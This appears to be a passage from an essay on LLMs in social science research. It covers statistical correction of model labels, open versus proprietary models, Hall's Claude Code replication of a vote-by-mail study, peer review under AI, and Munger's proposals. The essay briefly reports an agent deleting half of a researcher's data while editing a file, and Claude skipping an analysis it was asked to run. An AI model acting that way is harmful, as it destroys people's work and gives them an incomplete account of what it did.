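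The correction also gives a more accurate margin of error. If a researcher has model labels for 10,000 posts per group and hand-labels another 500 from each, the standard error of the corrected gap is about 1.9 points. Without the correction it is 0.6 points, but the estimated gap is wrong. With the 1,000 human labels alone it would be 2.9 points, and matching the precision of the corrected estimate would take more than twice as many hand-labelled posts. Ludwig and colleagues report that corrected estimates are often more precise than those from human labels alone.

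With only 50 hand-labelled posts per group, however, the standard error rises to 5.7 points, and the researcher would usually miss a true gap of 5 points. Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off. Correction methods reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Analysing only 100 human labels gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting them.

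Many researchers skip the human labels altogether. Of the 85 papers in Baumann and colleagues' review that recommended LLM annotation, 48 did not address validation. Ludwig and colleagues show that without human labels, the choice of model or prompt can change an estimate's size, significance and even its sign, and the researcher cannot tell which version is right.

All of this assumes that the human labels are correct. *AI and Research Methods* argues that human labels become a less reliable standard as models match or exceed people on some tasks. This matters little for Munger's 2019 measure, which was meant to capture how easy people find a text. It matters more when students apply an expert's codebook, since a tired student may be wrong where the model is right. Ludwig and colleagues define the standard as the label the researcher would assign with unlimited time, which suggests paying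 for a few very careful labels instead of many quick ones.

### Models that their owners can change

Human labels show how well a model worked on one set of documents at one time, and that check no longer applies if the owner later changes the model. Spirling (2023) made this argument in *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science*, published in *Nature* a few months after ChatGPT's release. A team that tries to repeat a study can't know whether the model will have the same training data or whether the company will still support it. Spirling also objected on ethical grounds that the undisclosed training text might include people's private messages.

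Argyle, Busby and Gubler add that leading systems now combine several models and other programs, which change in ways most social scientists using them can't identify. They conclude that researchers must justify a model's output "every single time", because a check from an earlier study may not apply to the next one. A change during a project would be especially harmful, because it could make documents labelled in March look different from those labelled in May.

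Despite these concerns, GPT models, which are easy to use and need no special hardware, appeared in more than 80% of the studies that Baumann and colleagues reviewed. Spirling, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Open Source Large Language Models*, acknowledged their convenience but expected researchers to move to open models, as many methodologists had moved from commercial statistics programs to R and Python. Three years later, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) still saw a need to urge psychologists to put open models first, in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*.

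Using open-weight models addresses part of the objection, because nobody can change or withdraw a copy that a researcher has stored with the data. McLaren and colleagues used only open-weight models for this reason, and because they could measure the energy used by running the models locally. But Spirling also wanted researchers to be able to inspect the training data, which many developers of open-weight models don't release. A stored model can also make the same mistakes every time, so researchers still need human labels.

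Researchers who prefer a proprietary model can at least archive its output. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026), a study of how to make annotation cheaper, comes with all its prompts, raw model outputs and analysis code. With these, anyone can rerun the statistics or compare the labels with a new human reading. But once the model is no longer available, they can't try a different prompt on it or use it to label new documents.

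### Does repeating past work matter?

Munger, by contrast, calls the replication reforms of the past decade backward-looking in his 2026 essay on the forms of social science. Because the world, the data and the methods change, he sees little reason to "care very much" about whether researchers can repeat earlier work. He would keep a paper's central theoretical logic and update its data, and perhaps its methods and theory. This view follows from his work on temporal validity and from his Twitter experiment, whose posted files did not help anyone who wanted to rerun it.

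He still supports some checking. The essay says that researchers should be concerned about archiving, and in *Peer Review 2027* Munger encourages journals to try using LLMs to check that a paper's code produces its results. Such checks are also becoming easier. In *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell repeats a colleague's description of replication as important, unprestigious and very tedious, and welcomes having AI do it.

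The larger difficulty is that updating a finding requires some of the repeatability that Munger plays down. His example, a public dashboard of partisan hostility built on the American National Election Studies, would work only because the survey keeps its questions the same. If the wording changed every time, nobody could tell whether different answers reflected a change in opinion or the new wording.

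An AI system that updates a study automatically can create the same problem by switching models. Suppose the hostile-post example compared two years instead of two groups, and the true share was 30% in both 2024 and 2026. The 2024 model catches 80% of hostile posts, its 2026 replacement catches 90%, and both wrongly flag 5% of the rest. The dashboard will show hostility rising from 27.5% to 30.5%, although only the model has changed.

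To separate the two kinds of change, the researcher can run the new model on the old posts:

$$m_{\text{new}}^{2026}-m_{\text{old}}^{2024}=\left(m_{\text{new}}^{2026}-m_{\text{new}}^{2024}\right)+\left(m_{\text{new}}^{2024}-m_{\text{old}}^{2024}\right)$$

The first bracket compares the two years using one model, and the second compares the two models on the same posts. Here the new model also gives 30.5% for 2024, so the first bracket is zero and the whole 3-point rise comes from the switch. The researcher needs the original posts and result for this, but not a working copy of the old model, so archived data would be enough even if that model was proprietary and its owner had withdrawn it.

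This comparison still assumes that the new model is equally accurate for both years. If it catches only 85% of the hostile posts from 2024 because the slang has dated, the estimate for that year will be 29%, creating a false rise of 1.5 points. Researchers can correct this with new human labels for posts from each period. Munger is right that rerunning old code on old data would not reveal the error, but correcting it requires the old posts.

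## 2026: automated papers, peer review and Munger's proposals

On 3 January 2026 the Stanford political economist Andy Hall released a research paper produced by a coding agent, an LLM system that writes and runs analysis code with little human direction. Hall used Anthropic's Claude Code to extend a 2020 article he had co-written. Counties in California, Utah and Washington had switched to universal voting by mail at different times, so Hall and his colleagues could compare those that had switched with those that had not. They found that mailing every voter a ballot raised turnout by about 2 percentage points and gave neither party much advantage.

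Hall described the procedure in an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?* He gave the article and its data to the ordinary Claude chatbot, which wrote a long plan naming data sources, methods and software packages. Claude Code then worked through the plan one stage at a time, while Hall did little except tell it to continue. Claude Code reproduced the old results, collected election returns up to 2024, reran the analysis and drafted the text. Hall wrote in Free Systems' *The 100x Research Institution* that this took under an hour and cost about $10, compared with roughly $1,040 for two days of work by a skilled graduate student.

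Hall then commissioned Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, to do the same extension without AI and look for mistakes in Claude's version. Straus and Hall (2026), in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, report that Claude correctly dated the switch in 29 of 30 California counties. Straus had at first made the same mistake about the thirtieth. Claude also missed several races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington. These errors barely changed the main estimates, shown here in percentage points:

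| Effect of voting by mail | Original, to 2018 | Claude, to 2024 | Straus, to 2024 | Straus, with all of California switched from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On turnout | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| On Democrats' vote share | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The last column concerns a more serious problem. California mailed ballots to all its voters from 2020, but Claude still counted a county as having switched only when it adopted an older state programme. When Straus counted every county that mailed ballots to all voters, no county was left for comparison after 2020, so the new elections could add little information about the policy. Hall told Grossmann that most human assistants would have missed this too, but that an exceptional one would have raised it. The formula for carrying a result forward in time works only if the treatment stays the same, and the treatment in California had changed.

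The instructions had also asked for a comparison of the periods before and after 2018, but Claude skipped it. When Straus ran the comparison, the estimated effect on turnout fell from 2.3–2.6 points in the earlier period to 0.1–1.3 in the later one, depending on how the analysis adjusted for trends. The new law is a likely reason, since joining the programme matters less if everyone already gets a ballot.

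Claude did worst on analyses that the 2020 article did not contain. Straus found them hard to follow, and Claude had kept poor records of its choices. Hall concluded that it was an extremely fast and cheap research assistant that still needed an expert to supervise it. He called the task close to a best case because it had an existing design and well-organised public data. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the January demonstration had already impressed colleagues who had been sceptical. After a year spent mostly looking for things AI could not do, Pepinsky (2026) wrote in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* that Claude Code looked like a "game-changer" for social scientists.

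### More papers of the same kind

Henry Farrell writes in *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* that Hall had suggested, the day before the release, that Claude Code would let one academic write thousands of papers a year, especially survey experiments. Farrell thinks survey experiments have become a genre. Journals reject most of what they receive, so researchers copy what has been accepted before, and random assignment makes it easy to tell a causal story without learning much about politics. LLMs are very good at reproducing genres. Farrell compares them to Yugoslav singers of the 1930s, who composed long tales from stock phrases and plots. If LLMs make familiar kinds of paper much easier to produce, he expects more research on already popular questions and fewer surprises.

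His main evidence is a *Nature* study of more than 40 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published more, received more citations and were promoted sooner, but their work covered a narrower range of topics. These are only associations. The study also identified explicit uses of AI, such as machine learning for data analysis, rather than papers that LLMs had helped to write, so it supports Farrell's prediction by analogy.

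Farrell also describes LLMs as poor at producing useful novelty, which is a risky assumption about systems that improve so quickly. His argument doesn't depend on it, because a model capable of original work will still produce routine papers if its user needs them for tenure. Farrell later added a link to Munger's work, saying that Munger starts from a similar perspective. Both think career incentives created the problem well before LLMs.

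### Four futures for peer review

Journals would be the first to deal with the extra papers. In November 2025 Munger brought together editors from political science, communication and sociology in Florence, and in January 2026 he and eight other editors released *Peer Review 2027*. *Peer Review 2027* compares possible futures partly by whether each would last once everyone had adapted to it. Scalene (2026), a newsletter on peer review, lists its four scenarios. The first two are "Let it Rip" and "Shut It Down". In the third, editors and reviewers may use AI but authors may not. In the fourth, AI produces more work and people do more of the evaluating.

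The second and third both restrict authors. Munger, who warns that his summary may not reflect every co-author's view, thinks such rules would collapse because authors gain too much by breaking them. A self-interested author obeys a ban only if

$$qF \geq b$$

where $b$ is the benefit of using AI, $F$ is the cost of exposure and $q$ is the chance that someone proves the violation. The inequality isn't Munger's, but it captures his comparison with plagiarism. A copied passage is its own proof, so $q$ is high once anyone looks. Nobody can reliably prove that an author had help with code or prose, so $q$ is low. Harsher penalties would raise $F$, but with such uncertain evidence they would also fall on innocent authors.

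"Let it Rip" has no such rule for authors to break, but the supply of reviews is a problem. Reviewing earns academics little, and Munger thinks the system can't survive if even a small group greatly increases its output. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year, rejects 40% without review and sends each of the rest to three reviewers, so it needs 1,800 reviews. If submissions rise by half and the number of reviews stays the same, the editors must reject 60% without review.

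The editors therefore recommend the fourth scenario. Authors could use AI openly, and journals would encourage it for some practical tasks. Universities and journals would put more money and prestige into evaluation, which Munger and colleagues call "irreplaceably human". Submission fees, with exemptions for poorer authors, could discourage careless submissions. The editors also discuss capping how many papers an author may submit, but do not yet endorse it. Because they expect any rules to need revision, they want journals to collect disclosures of AI use, track submission and rejection rates, and survey researchers regularly.

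The plan's weak point is that reviewers can break rules too. They are usually anonymous and often overworked, and editors can't prove that an LLM wrote a review any more than they can prove it wrote a paper. Scalene summarises a study in which a detection program classified about 20% of 2025 reviews for a leading machine learning conference as AI-generated, and 12% of those for *Nature Communications*. Such programs make mistakes, but the figures suggest that a rule requiring human reviews would face much the same problem as a ban on authors using LLMs. Paying reviewers or giving them public credit might help by making careful work more worthwhile.

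Some management scholars would rather use LLMs in peer review. *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes a trained LLM as a first reviewer, with human oversight and a right for authors to contest its output. Some evidence suggests this could work. The economist John Cochrane said that comments from Refine, an AI reviewing tool, matched the best referee reports of his career, and it caught a sign error in his mathematics. Grossmann finds LLM reviews about as good as his own and more consistent than those journals usually send back, but he still prefers his own for identifying the one problem that matters. That division of labour seems sensible, and it is compatible with the fourth scenario if people still make the decisions.

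### Are the extra papers arriving?

In early 2026 Munger predicted that submissions to top political science journals would rise by 50% in the coming year, according to Brookings' *The train has left the station*. The article also cites a study in *Science*, using data through July 2024, which estimated that authors who used LLMs to help them write became 36% more productive. Messing, one of the article's authors, estimates that submissions to a preprint server, where computer scientists post papers without waiting for a journal, have run 6–13% above seasonally adjusted expectations since the launch of Claude Code in February 2025.

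A field's total output rises by a smaller percentage than each LLM user's, because only some authors use LLMs. If a quarter of authors each produced 36% more papers, the total would rise by 9%, and if all of them did, it would rise by 36%. For the total to rise by the 50% Munger forecasts, coding agents would have to raise output by more than earlier models did, or more people would have to submit papers. Neither estimate measures submissions to political science journals, so they can't be used to test his forecast.

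Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. While 81% had used AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent every week. That share was 39% among economists and 25% among political scientists. Anthropic recruited respondents for a study that offered access to Claude Code, the coding agent it sells, so the true rates were probably lower.

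Users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers in the previous six months than others in the same discipline and career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. These users may already have been more productive, and most of those six months came before Hall's demonstration. Agents might also help more with starting a paper than with finishing it. The results fit a smaller increase as well as they fit a wave of papers that had not yet reached the journals. Anthropic's team is running an experiment that gives some researchers access to Claude Code, which should help separate the tool's effect from existing differences between researchers who choose to use it and those who don't.

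### Alternatives to the article

Munger had used LLMs in his own work by then. About two years after attacking simulated subjects, he described his research uses of AI in *AI as Normal Science* as real but "modest contributions". He dictated the first draft of his 2026 chapter *AI Allows More Diversity in the Forms of Social Science* to Claude while walking his infant son, then rewrote or deleted the passages that Claude had added.

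In the chapter, Munger criticizes the journal article. Every article combines a literature review, a theory, data and results into one persuasive story, and universities give credit for little else. Munger argues that methodologists know how to assess each component but pay little attention to whether the components fit together. He proposes a database that would record theories, methods and evidence separately, along with the ways researchers have combined them.

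His best example is rainfall. Researchers often treat rain as a natural experiment because nobody chooses the weather. Suppose rain on election day lowers turnout by 2 points and the governing party's vote share by 1 point. A researcher might conclude that each one-point drop in turnout lowers the party's share by half a point. That is right only if rain affects the vote solely through turnout. If rain also puts people in a bad mood, and this alone lowers the party's share by 0.6 points, turnout accounts for only 0.4 points of the fall, or 0.2 for each point of turnout. Other researchers use rain to study other causes, each assuming that the cause they study is the only channel. Jonathan Mellon had to compile these conflicting assumptions painstakingly. Munger thinks AI could now do this for all published quantitative research. The resulting database would also show which combinations of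 theory and evidence nobody has tried.

Someone building the database must decide when two articles are about the same thing. "Socioeconomic status" can mean a person's income, a family's income, or a mixture of wealth, education and occupation, and scholars choose among these partly because they hold different theories. Merging the definitions would hide this disagreement, but keeping them all separate would make it hard to combine anything. The rainfall example avoids most of this problem because everyone agrees on what rain is.

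Munger's second proposal is to publish some findings as data and code that AI keeps up to date, which extends his view that social science should look forward instead of repeating old studies. In a footnote he also suggests discounting findings whose methods no longer meet current standards, and expects this to get "very nasty". Hall wants something similar for voting by mail, a public dashboard that would collect new results after every election. Hall's own demonstration shows the danger that an automatic system could have kept updating the estimate after California's law had changed what the estimate measured, and each new number would have looked more precise. Someone who follows election law would still have to check whether the question made sense.

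The third proposal is for laboratories to divide up large experiments. Munger's model is work by James Houghton and Duncan Watts, who have pairs of people with opposing political views discuss an issue online and randomly vary the conditions. If a conversation has five features with three possible settings each, there are 3⁵ = 243 versions. At three versions per article, covering them all would take 81 articles, each with its own claim to theoretical novelty. If labs agreed on measures, they could add their results to a common set. Munger limits the proposal to subjects with a fairly settled theory, which excludes much of political science.

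Munger concedes that none of this will spread unless it helps people get jobs. Graduate students far outnumber permanent posts, and the most important thing most of them write is the article they show to hiring committees. Making research easier could even hurt them, because if everyone can produce more, committees can demand more. Munger sees no solution from within science. Hall gives a small piece of evidence about these incentives in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* He reports that 70 people copied his voting study after he put it online for others to build on, but nearly all of them left their copies untouched. Curiosity may explain many of the copies, but an academic who had improved one would have earned little professional credit for it.

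### Neither a ban nor a hundred times more papers

*Saving Academics from Themselves*, which Munger wrote for a general audience, argues against two responses to AI. One is to ban it and make colleagues sign statements that they did not use it. Munger thinks this would turn academics into something like a dockworkers' union, protecting a way of life from more efficient tools. The other is to use AI to produce many more papers. Against this, he cites a 1963 letter to *Science* by Bernard Forscher about scientists who became so absorbed in making bricks that they forgot about buildings. Munger sees an article as a by-product of years spent designing a study and revising one's ideas, and he thinks expertise comes from those years. He wants academics to spend the time AI saves on reading, which many have told him privately they hardly do.

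Munger uses Hall's demonstration as his example of multiplying output, and loosely describes it as Claude designing and carrying out a published paper in a weekend. Claude had extended a paper that people had designed years earlier. The distinction supports Munger's point, because the design was the part that required expertise.

Munger also wants academics to check research by amateurs and machines. People without training can now run surveys and statistical analyses with AI, and he expects them to fool themselves on questions where they already have a view. One author made several elementary survey mistakes when he tried to estimate how many people take GLP-1 weight-loss drugs. He noticed because the result was absurd, but a plausible wrong answer would have been more dangerous. Munger thinks trained methodologists should offer help and public reviews on questions that citizens care about.

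The difficulty is the time that checking takes. Claude took under an hour to extend the voting study, while Straus needed several days to check it. Even at two working days each, checking 100 such papers would take one person 40 weeks. Experts could check a random sample, or leave the routine parts to software. Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether coding agents could reproduce published findings from the original data and code, and report near-perfect accuracy. But rerunning the original code would not have revealed that California had changed its law, so experts would still have to do the hardest part of the checking.

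Munger also co-authored *Toward Responsible AI Scientists for Social Science* (Alizadeh, Margetts and colleagues), a more technical set of recommendations with 15 authors. Meysam Alizadeh conceived the paper and wrote the first draft, and Munger was one of seven others who contributed content, so its positions are not simply his. The paper recommends an AI "co-scientist" that helps researchers instead of an autonomous one that replaces them. One part of it would set out competing definitions of a concept, another would link theories to data and past findings, and a third would log every prompt and change of analysis. Nobody had yet tested these parts in social science, and the paper presents them as ideas to try.

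They suggest starting with reproduction checks and subjects with plenty of established data, such as elections. They think AI could eventually assist with the whole workflow when researchers observe behaviour online, but should mostly help with preparation and analysis when researchers must be physically present. They advise against using silicon samples to estimate real attitudes or voting intentions, and against fully automating interviews with vulnerable people.

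### The optimists' reply

Hall accepts more of this criticism than his talk of "100x" research suggests. In his later essay, part of a series that OpenAI funded, he says the aim is a hundred times more knowledge rather than a hundred times more papers. He had expected to need fewer people, but found that agents worked well only when a person supplied ideas and judgement, so he hired more than ten research fellows. Within two months the fellows had several projects under way, including one showing that AI models recommended Japan's Communist Party to left-wing voters unusually often. Hall also shares Farrell's fear that research will drift towards whatever AI can easily count.

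The Brookings authors emphasise work that social scientists previously lacked the time or skill to do. They expect more checks of existing results and better tools for the public. Messing used an agent to turn a statistical method into a well-documented software package in just over a day. An agent also deleted half of his data while editing a file, though he recovered it. The authors worry more that hundreds of researchers will analyse the same convenient dataset. If those researchers test 200 effects that don't exist, about 10 will reach the usual 5% threshold by chance, and those are the most likely to become papers. Logging each researcher's analyses would not solve this, because each might have run only one honest test.

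Cheap agents could also help scholars who can't afford research assistants, but the Brookings authors recognise that richer universities may pull further ahead. In Anthropic's survey, researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use coding agents, and those with typically male names used them at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names. Even among these respondents, who were interested enough to sign up, 70% were more optimistic about AI helping them write publishable papers than about its effect on social science.
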